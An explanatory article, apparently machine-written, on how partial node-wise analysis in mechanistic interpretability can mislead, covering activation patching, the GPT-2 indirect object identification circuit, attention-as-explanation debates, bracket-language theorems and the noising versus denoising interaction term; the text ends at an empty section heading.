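# Partial node-wise analysis in mechanistic interpretability: how it misleads and how to check for it

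## What is a circuit, and what is partial node-wise analysis?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Engineers design a language model's training, but they do not write the procedures that the trained model runs. A researcher picks one behaviour, looks for the internal parts that produce it, and tries to work out what each part contributes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares this work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, which involves taking it apart, forming a hypothesis about each piece, and then testing those hypotheses.

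Partial node-wise analysis means drawing conclusions about a network from only some of its parts, or from parts studied one at a time, without testing how they work with the rest. Some of this is unavoidable because nobody can test every combination of parts. The results are often correct, but an explanation can pass the test used and still be wrong about the network.

### The transformer as a graph

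Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

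Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of describing this machinery that much later work adopts. They treat the running vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. Write $x_i$ for the stream entering layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ for head $j$ of that layer and $m_i$ for its MLP block. Leaving aside some rescaling, the layer computes

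$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i' + m_i(x_i').$$

If the stream holds (1, 0), the heads together add (0, 2) and the MLP block adds (3, −1), then the next layer receives (4, 1). Because components add to the stream without overwriting it, a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote, unless some component in between has added the negative of it.

This additivity justifies drawing the network as a graph whose nodes are the components. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output, however many layers lie between them. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads across 12 layers, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery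 for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in it. Their search algorithm kept 68 edges for the task of completing a range of years, such as "from 1517 to 15", with a later year.

The researcher decides what counts as a node. It may be a whole layer, an attention head, a single neuron, or a feature that a second network has learned to extract from the activations. None of these is obviously the natural unit. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. What counts as a circuit therefore depends on the researcher's choices too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. They acknowledge that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges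 and measures the performance.

### Removing and replacing activations

To find out whether a node matters, researchers change its activation (the output it computes on a given input) and measure how the model's answer changes. One measure is the logit difference. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the logits are 15 and 12, the difference is 3, and "Mary" is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as "John".

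In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust logit difference more than the alternatives. It ignores components that raise both names equally, such as one that predicts only that some name comes next. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component also contributes to the logit difference roughly linearly, whereas the same contribution can move a probability by 1 or 40 percentage points depending on where it started. However, a model running on a corrupted input usually favours the wrong name strongly, so a change that damages the model lowers that name's logit and looks like a partial recovery.

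Ablation removes a node's information by replacing its activation with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the node's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on a single other input. Resample ablation is also a form of activation patching, which runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. Usually one is a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour, and the other is a corrupted prompt that differs in some fact that changes the answer. Here the corrupted prompt could be "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run is called noising, and the reverse is called denoising.

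Suppose that head A contributes +2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and that its average contribution over a reference set is +0.4. Everything else contributes +1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one.

| Run | Head A | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, unchanged | +2.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| Clean, A zero-ablated | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
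| Clean, A mean-ablated | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Clean, A noised (resample ablation) | −2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted, unchanged | −2.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Corrupted, A denoised | +2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

Head A's measured effect is 2, 1.6 or 4, depending on the replacement. No replacement is neutral, but zero is a worse choice than some because it is an arbitrary value, and later nodes may rely on the average activation as a constant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, prefer mean and resample ablation, which keep activations closer to their normal range. However, both delete only what varies between the inputs. With the pair of prompts above, a head that detects "a name is due" will show no effect, because a name is due in both.

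In the table, noising and denoising both shift the result by 4. They agree because the effects in that example simply add up. Suppose instead that a later node adds 3 to the logit difference if heads A *and* B both carry clean information, and adds nothing otherwise. Noising A takes the result from 3 to 0, but denoising A leaves it at 0 because B is still corrupted. If the later node needs only A *or* B, noising A does nothing and denoising A restores the full 3. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore read noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. A single node's score can include an interaction effect, which depends on the state of other nodes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows this in general.

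Researchers can also patch an edge instead of a node. Patching a node changes what every later component reads from it, while patching an edge changes this for only one chosen component and so affects fewer routes through the network.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The sentence about John and Mary comes from the best-studied example in the field. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) examines how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a sentence contains two names, one of which appears again as the giver, and the model has to continue with the other. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the mean logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

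A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and saying the one left. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. They worked backwards from the logits, at each step looking for the heads that directly influenced the ones already found. In the table, "9.6" means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero. A head "attends" to a position when it draws information from there.

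| Group | Heads | Role in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position of the following word, "and" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | At the second "John", attend to that "and" and signal that "John" has occurred before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
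| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", read these signals from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally; take over much of the work when the name movers are missing |

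The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. The evidence for the labels is uneven, but it is strong for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues passed name tokens directly through each name mover's weights, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they could only speculate that making the right answer less likely hedges the model's predictions and avoids large losses when it is wrong. Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like ordinary name movers and the other four have different attention patterns.

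Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had found all the name movers, they ablated the three they knew of at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues gave three criteria for judging a proposed circuit, and most later work uses some version of them. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the circuit runs normally and everything else in the graph is ablated.

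A circuit is *faithful* if it performs like the model, meaning that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Many researchers report the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$ instead. If the model scores 3.0 and the circuit scores 2.4, the gap is 0.6 and the ratio is 80%. The published ratio for the IOI circuit is 87%.

Faithfulness cannot reveal a spare route. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough to produce a logit difference of 3. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure perfect faithfulness. *Completeness* is the criterion that catches the omission. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, one removes $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and the two should still match:

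$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{is small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

If $C = C_1$ and we remove all of it, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 3. The incompleteness score is therefore 3.

*Minimality* guards against the opposite fault, a circuit padded with nodes that do nothing. For each node $v$ in the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other circuit nodes such that, with $K$ already gone, removing $v$ makes a large difference:

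$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}.$$

The criterion needs the set $K$ because a circuit can contain spare routes. In the circuit made of both $C_1$ and $C_2$, deleting one node of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is running, but deleting the same node after $C_2$ has been removed lowers the score from 3 to 0. In practice this criterion gets the least attention, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest circuit.

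### Four ways of being partial

A researcher may study one part of a network in isolation, for instance by plotting where an attention head attends or inspecting one weight matrix, and infer what that part does. The researcher doesn't intervene on the network, and accounts for the rest of it only through assumptions. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls methods that examine only individual components "myopic".

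To score parts one at a time, the researcher intervenes on each node in turn by ablating or patching it, restores it before moving to the next, and ranks the nodes by effect. This is the normal way to begin a search, but it can miss nodes that the model needs as a group. In the IOI work, Wang and colleagues ablated each MLP block separately and found that the model still did the task well, except when they removed the first block. When they ablated all the blocks after the first together, the model could no longer do the task. A ranking by single effects would have put those eleven blocks near the bottom.

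A faithfulness test keeps a few nodes and ablates the rest. It tests the nodes jointly, which is better than scoring them one at a time, but in a network that no longer resembles the original. The score also depends on which nodes the test ablates. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP block running, so their score measures the 26 heads together with all of those blocks.

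The remaining form is to patch only part of a node's activation. A node's output is a vector with many dimensions, and a feature such as "the repeated name came first" may occupy a single direction in it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the operation. Given a unit vector $v$ and a node's activations on prompts A and B, one replaces the component along $v$ and leaves everything else as it was:

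$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (v^\top \text{act}_A - v^\top \text{act}_B)\, v.$$

With $\text{act}_A = (3, 0)$, $\text{act}_B = (1, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the patched activation is (3, 4). Neither prompt produced that vector, and perhaps no ordinary prompt would.

### Why researchers work this way

Testing every subset of nodes is impractical because a network with $n$ nodes has $2^n$ subsets. Scoring the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one by one takes 144 interventions, but testing every subset of them would take about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67 million subsets, and each needs a run over many sentences. At the level of edges, the number of subsets has more than 9,000 digits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes finding a minimal circuit as a known intractable problem, which is why the available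 methods all approximate.

Sampling subsets can miss ways in which a circuit is incomplete. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues drew subsets $K$ at random and also removed whole groups of heads, and the circuit looked complete by both tests. They then built $K$ greedily, adding at each step the node that most increased the mismatch between circuit and model. This search found sets with an incompleteness score as high as 3.09, compared with a full logit difference of 3.56. These sets cut across the named groups, in combinations that nobody would have thought to try.

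### Incomplete explanations and illusions

An explanation can be incomplete without being false. A researcher who finds $C_1$ and reports that the model has this route to the answer is right, and a later researcher can add $C_2$ without retracting anything. The IOI circuit was incomplete in this sense before researchers added the backup heads.

An interpretability illusion is a different kind of failure, in which an explanation passes the test used but does not reflect the network's computation. According to Makelov and colleagues, a patch should change the output in the expected way if and only if what was patched really represents the concept in the model's own computation. In an illusion, the output changes as predicted but the "only if" half fails, because the patch produces the effect by a route the model does not ordinarily use. Adding more parts to such an explanation will not fix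 it, because what it already claims is untrue. Makelov and colleagues cite an early case from computer vision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular methods for highlighting the important pixels of an image gave results that did not depend on whether the network had been trained.

The same experiment can lead to a true but incomplete claim or a false one, depending on the wording. "These heads can produce the answer when the others are ablated" describes what was measured. The stronger claim, "These heads are how the model produces the answer", is false in the network with two routes, even though the faithfulness score is perfect.

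## Can one attention head or weight matrix be interpreted on its own?

A plot of attention weights is one of the easiest things to get out of a transformer, but inferring what a head does from it can be misleading. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one. The weights add up to 1 and show where the head draws its information from. If a head at "to" puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", a reader might naturally conclude that the head looks up the name. After researchers had argued about attention plots for four years, Wen and colleagues gave a formal account of how this kind of inference can fail, using a task simple enough to describe its solutions mathematically.

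### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied mainly recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. One network correctly classified a film review as negative, giving it a score of 0.01, and attended heavily to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then searched for different attention weights that would not change the prediction, and found a set that emphasised "was" and also gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

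They also compared attention with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the rank correlation with that measure was about 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation with a second measure, based on gradients, was about 0.44, but it rose to about 0.67 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. A likely reason is that in a recurrent network the vector at "waste" already holds information about the surrounding words, so attention to that position is not attention to that word alone. The same is true of transformers after their first layer. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads attend to the word "and" because an earlier head has left information about "John" there, but someone who saw only the attention plot might conclude that these heads respond to conjunctions.

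Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights into an already trained network, for each review separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Also, the fact that a second set of weights exists doesn't prove that the network did not use the first. On this view, attention offers one explanation of the prediction, though others are possible.

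Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether these tasks needed learned attention by retraining the networks with uniform attention weights. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and missed cases, fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. If a network does almost as well without learned attention, its attention plot cannot explain much, and changing the weights proves little. Where attention did help, the learned weights were far from arbitrary. On a task of diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, they used the learned weights to guide a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. It scored 0.753 with those weights and 0.404 with uniform ones.

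They also proposed training the same network several times from different random starting weights (seeds) to see how much attention varies from the seed alone. Across eight seeds, attention was fairly steady on short film-review sentences but varied a good deal on the negative diabetes cases. This made the dispute easier to settle by experiment, because researchers could check whether other trained networks actually use different attention weights, rather than whether different attention weights could give the same answer.

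Single neurons can be misleading in a similar way. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) applied this method to BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Within one dataset a neuron seemed to encode a single simple concept, but the top sentences from another dataset shared an unrelated one. This happens partly because any dataset covers a narrow slice of possible English. The sentences furthest along some direction in BERT's internal space will often resemble each other simply because the dataset has a cluster there. The illusion also affected combinations of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest testing on several datasets.

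### Bracket languages and the expected stack

Wen and colleagues worked with Dyck languages, which are sets of correctly nested bracket strings. For example, ([{}]) is correctly nested, but ([)] is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, so in ([{}]) it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A bounded Dyck language has a maximum depth. The model reads a string from left to right and predicts the next bracket.

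After "([{}", the only legal closing bracket is "]", because "[" is the most recent bracket still open. A programmer would track this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when it is closed. A transformer could do something equivalent if a head always attended to the bracket at the top of the stack. Someone inspecting the head would hope to see this pattern, which Ebrahimi and colleagues described in 2020.

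The task suits this kind of study because the correct depth and stack top are known at every position and very small models can do it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports two-layer models with one head per layer, trained on 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. These models chose the correct closing bracket between 98.2% and 100% of the time when it came at least ten positions after its opening bracket.

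### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues' first theorem concerns a two-layer transformer with a "minimal" first layer, meaning that the layer's output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. They asked what the second layer's attention must look like for the model to predict optimally on strings of any length.

A head has a query matrix $W_Q$, a key matrix $W_K$ and a value matrix $W_V$. When the token with vector $y$ attends to an earlier token with vector $x$, the attention weight is proportional to $\exp(x^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, y)$, and the head copies $W_V x$ in that proportion. A normalisation step then rescales the total to a standard length, so only its direction matters. Leaving aside a further detail of the normalisation, each earlier token contributes

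$$u(x, y) = \exp(x^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, y)\; W_V x.$$

The proof works by inserting brackets that should make no difference. Take the two prefixes "([]" and "{[]". Both end in the same bracket at the same depth, but the first needs ")" to close it and the second needs "}". Now insert the matched pair "[]" into both, $\beta$ times over. Every inserted pair closes immediately, so the correct continuations stay the same. If $v$ is the head's original total for one of the prefixes, and $x_o$ and $x_c$ are the vectors of the inserted opening and closing brackets, the new total is

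$$v + \beta\,\big(u(x_o, y) + u(x_c, y)\big).$$

If the part in the large brackets is not zero, it becomes much larger than $v$ as $\beta$ grows. Only $v$ differs between the prefixes, so after rescaling, the two totals become nearly identical and the model can no longer choose the right bracket to close. A model that works at any length must therefore have $u(x_o, y) + u(x_c, y) = 0$, so that each matched pair cancels. The argument resembles the pumping lemma from formal language theory, which also works by repeating part of a string.

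For the pair to cancel, the value vectors $W_V x_o$ and $W_V x_c$ must point in opposite directions, and the attention weights must make up for any difference in their lengths. If the value vectors are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), the closing bracket must receive exactly three times as much attention as the opening one. The value vectors do not depend on which token is attending, so this ratio must be the same for any two closing brackets $y_1$ and $y_2$ that do the attending:

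$$(x_o - x_c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(y_1 - y_2) = 0.$$

Theorem 1 also proves the converse, that if this balance condition holds, some choice of the remaining weights makes the model optimal. The condition fixes how attention divides within a matched pair, but not how much each pair gets relative to other pairs or to unclosed brackets. This leaves so much freedom that, as Wen and colleagues put it, a layer's attention pattern can be "nearly randomized" without changing what the network does.

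In the extreme case, Corollary 1, $W_K^\top W_Q$ is zero, which trivially satisfies the condition and makes every attention weight equal. A transformer with this uniform attention can still solve the task. In the prefix "([]{", for example, the two square brackets cancel and leave "(" at depth 1 and "{" at depth 2. The MLP block then picks the deeper of the two and predicts "}". Anyone who plotted this head's attention would see a flat pattern and might conclude that the head does nothing useful, even though it gathers all the information the MLP block needs. Wen and colleagues also give examples of attention patterns that look interpretable but are misleading.

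Real training uses strings of limited length, where the inserted pairs never outweigh everything else. Theorem 2 covers this case and shows that a nearly optimal model must be approximately balanced. Some imbalance can remain, and it matters more as strings get longer. When Wen and colleagues added a penalty for imbalance during training, the models did better on strings longer than those they had trained on.

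### One weight matrix in two different networks

The effect of a weight matrix depends on what the next matrix does with its output, even though the weights, unlike attention patterns, don't change with the input. Suppose a network multiplies a number by 2 and then by a second weight. The network multiplies by 6 if the second weight is 3 and by 10 if it is 5, so the first weight alone doesn't determine what the network computes.

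Theorem 3 and Corollary 3 extend this to whole transformers. With high probability, a large transformer with random weights can be pruned, by setting some of those weights to zero, so that it closely approximates any given smaller transformer. This is possible because a large enough set of random numbers almost always contains a subset that adds up to nearly any target. For example, the set 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 contains 0.9 and −0.2, which add up to 0.7.

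Corollary 3 applies the result to two smaller transformers that compute different functions. It shows that each can be approximated by a pruned network, and that the two pruned networks can have the same matrix in any one position chosen in advance. Someone who examined only that matrix could not tell the two networks apart.

The proof is not evidence that trained networks look like this, since nobody builds language models by pruning random networks. It also covers only a single matrix, and researchers can often learn more by combining several, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested whether the name movers copy names.

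### What training finds

The theorems show that misleading solutions exist, but training might never reach them. Wen and colleagues therefore trained two-layer, one-head transformers on a Dyck language with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. The models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention usually did not match the stack-like pattern.

Wen and colleagues measured how much the attention patterns varied by training 40 models from different initialisations, running them on the same string, and adding up the squared differences between the attention weights of each pair of models.

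| Models compared | Average attention variation |
|---|---|
| Standard training, with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard training, without position information | 2.27 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |
| First layer constrained to the minimal form | 0.24 |

The attention patterns of two models that had learned the same task differed by 2.20, almost as much as two random patterns. Two heads that each focus on a different single token would differ by more than random patterns, which tend to spread their weight over many tokens. So a difference of 2.20 shows that the models' patterns are very different, but not that they are close to random noise.

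The models in the last row have a minimal first layer. Theorem 1 allows them a huge range of attention patterns, but training produced nearly the same one each time. The number of solutions that exist is evidently a poor guide to how many training will find. Wen and colleagues suggest that constraining the first layer steers training towards similar solutions. The result also indicates that much of the variety in the other models arises because their first layers can pass on different information, and the second layer's attention has to adapt to it. To interpret the second layer's head, one would need to know what information the first layer had passed on.

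This answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection in one setting, because these networks were trained normally and nobody altered their attention afterwards. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* draws a conclusion only about myopic methods, not about whether transformers can be interpreted at all. A head that differs from one training run to the next may do something definite in each, but one can't infer the algorithm from how the attention pattern looks. Wen and colleagues state that their results do not contradict work on circuits, which studies how several components act together.

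A later result on a related task supports that reading. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates whole transformers into RASP, a programming language whose basic operations mirror those of attention heads and MLP blocks. For one bracket-matching model with a single layer and a single head, the method produced a short program that matched the model's predictions on every test. The task was much easier than Wen and colleagues' because it had one type of bracket and a maximum depth of two, so the model only needed to keep count. Still, the result shows that a Dyck transformer can be interpretable when the analysis covers the whole model.

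### Evidence from language models

Bracket strings are very different from English, and a language model's heads might learn more uniform solutions from its training data. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* by training 26 variants of GPT-style models from different seeds, with 50 runs for most variants and five for those the size of GPT-2 small.

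Bali and colleagues matched each head in one model to the most similar head in the same layer of another, comparing attention weights over a fixed set of prompts. They scored similarity from 0 to 1 and averaged the best matches' scores across all the other runs. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Scores were lower on longer prompts. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so similar heads appearing in different layers explained little of the mismatch.

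The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. In GPT-2 small, that range includes the S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, although Bali and colleagues used general prompts rather than the IOI task. They also report that unstable heads matter more to the model's performance in later layers, but the correlations are small and noisy.

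These models vary much less than the bracket models did, at least in their early layers. Some of the remaining variation depends on training. Switching from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, made heads in the deeper models noticeably more consistent and barely changed performance. The residual stream was also more consistent than the heads that write to it, which suggests that models can split computation across heads differently and still produce similar intermediate results.

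Some simple kinds of attention head appear reliably across training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the immediately preceding token emerged in every seed of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, at roughly the same stage of training. A researcher who finds such a head in a new model can identify it with reasonable confidence, but interpreting an unfamiliar head from the middle layers calls for much more caution.

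Even a correctly described attention pattern may not explain the model's behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a language model not to use a particular word. Among the prompts where the pull towards that word was strongest, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages over heads don't help predict whether the model will obey, though they could hide a head that behaved differently. Attention weights show where a head gets information, but what it passes on also depends on $W_V$, and the effect on the answer depends on every later component.

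For this reason, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention plots as a source of hypotheses, which researchers need to check by ablation or a similar intervention. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) includes such a check. It describes individual heads with short programs, replaces the heads with these programs, and measures how the model's performance changes. Researchers cannot test a verbal description this way, because they cannot insert it into the network. A large drop in performance is good evidence that the program has missed something, but a small drop may mean either that the program is accurate or that the model hardly needed that head.

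## Why do tests of one component at a time misjudge its importance?

An obvious way to find out what a part of a machine does is to remove it and see what stops working. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on a processor that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System. Their simulation reproduces all 3,510 of its transistors and can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games.

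Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of these transistors are Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. Each transistor is part of a simple device, such as an adder, and removing it breaks any game that needs that device. The measurement is correct, but it depends on the game and the rest of the chip as well as the transistor, so it is a mistake to treat it as a property of the transistor alone.

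Testing one component at a time can lead to the same mistake in neural networks, and can also give a badly wrong estimate of the size of an effect. A processor of this kind has few redundant parts, but a neural network often contains several components that do similar work or work against each other.

### An OR and an AND, worked by hand

Heimersheim and Nanda compare noising with denoising using OR and AND relationships, which show how much the two methods' results can differ. Suppose nodes A and B feed a third node, whose output Y is the model's answer, and A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The last column adds a case in which each input contributes half of the answer.

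| Run | A | B | Y (OR) | Y (AND) | Y (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Effect of noising A* | | | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *Effect of denoising A* | | | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The results for B are the same. A researcher who only noises will discard both inputs of the OR, even though the answer depends entirely on them, and one who only denoises will discard both inputs of the AND. More prompts or more precise measurements would not help, because every number in the table is already exact.

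### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a general account of this disagreement, taken from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Here the treatment is the choice of prompt, and the intermediate variable is the activation of a component $M$. If $a$ is the clean prompt and $a'$ is the corrupted one, then $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the clean prompt when $M$ has its activation from the corrupted prompt.

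Noising measures what the model loses when $M$ alone is corrupted, which is the *natural indirect effect*:

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')).$$

Denoising measures what the model gains when $M$ alone is clean, which is the *pure indirect effect*:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

(Judea Pearl's original definition from 2001 gives the name "natural indirect effect" to the denoising quantity, so the terms do not always match across papers.) Subtracting one from the other leaves the *interaction*:

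$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a'), \qquad \text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

INT is the part of $M$'s effect that depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt or the corrupted one. $M$ matters more when the rest of the model is clean if INT is positive, and less if it is negative, for instance because another part of the model already performs the same function.

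For the OR, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the pure effect of 1 and leaves an NIE of 0. For the AND, INT is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the NIE of 1 consists entirely of interaction. For the sum, INT is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, so both kinds of patching give the same effect.

One can also split up the total effect of switching prompts, $\text{TE} = Y(a) - Y(a')$:

$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}, \qquad \text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a').$$

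The pure direct effect (PDE) is the effect of the rest of the model while $M$ stays corrupted. In the AND example, PIE and PDE are both 0 and INT is 1. Neither input has any effect without the other, so there is no good way to say how much of the answer is due to A.

### Why the residual stream makes interactions unavoidable

Noising a component $M$ doesn't isolate its contribution, because in a transformer some information can always get around $M$. The residual stream carries the outputs of all earlier components past $M$, and the other heads in the same layer also write to the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these routes the *bypass* of $M$. Patching $M$ leaves the bypass unchanged, and later layers read the sum of the bypass and $M$'s patched output.

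The effects of the two contributions don't simply add, because the attention, MLP blocks and normalisation in later layers are nonlinear. For example, suppose the later layers square the number in the stream. The stream holds 0 on the corrupted prompt, and on the clean prompt $M$ adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. Then $Y(a) = 3^2 = 9$, $Y(a, M(a')) = 2^2 = 4$, $Y(a', M(a)) = 1^2 = 1$ and $Y(a') = 0$. The component's clean contribution is 1 in both experiments, but its score is 5 by noising and 1 by denoising. The difference of 4 is the interaction.

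The general formula has the same form. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in what $M$ writes when the prompt changes, and $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation over the region between the four runs. In the example the second derivative of the square is 2, and 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The interaction therefore vanishes if the change of prompt does not affect $M$, if it does not affect the bypass, or if the later computation simply adds their effects. This last condition holds for most networks that researchers compile from hand-written programs as test cases, but one cannot expect it of a trained model.

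The formula also implies that interactions should be small when the two prompts are nearly the same. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking every attention head by NIE and by PIE, then correlating the two rankings (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation).

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
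| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years, starting year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the IOI task, using nearly identical prompts hides part of the circuit. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name in the same place, so the heads that detect repetition respond similarly to both prompts. Noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. With three unrelated names, one of those heads ranks second out of 144, but these are also the prompts that make the rankings disagree.

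### How the rankings misplace GPT-2's heads

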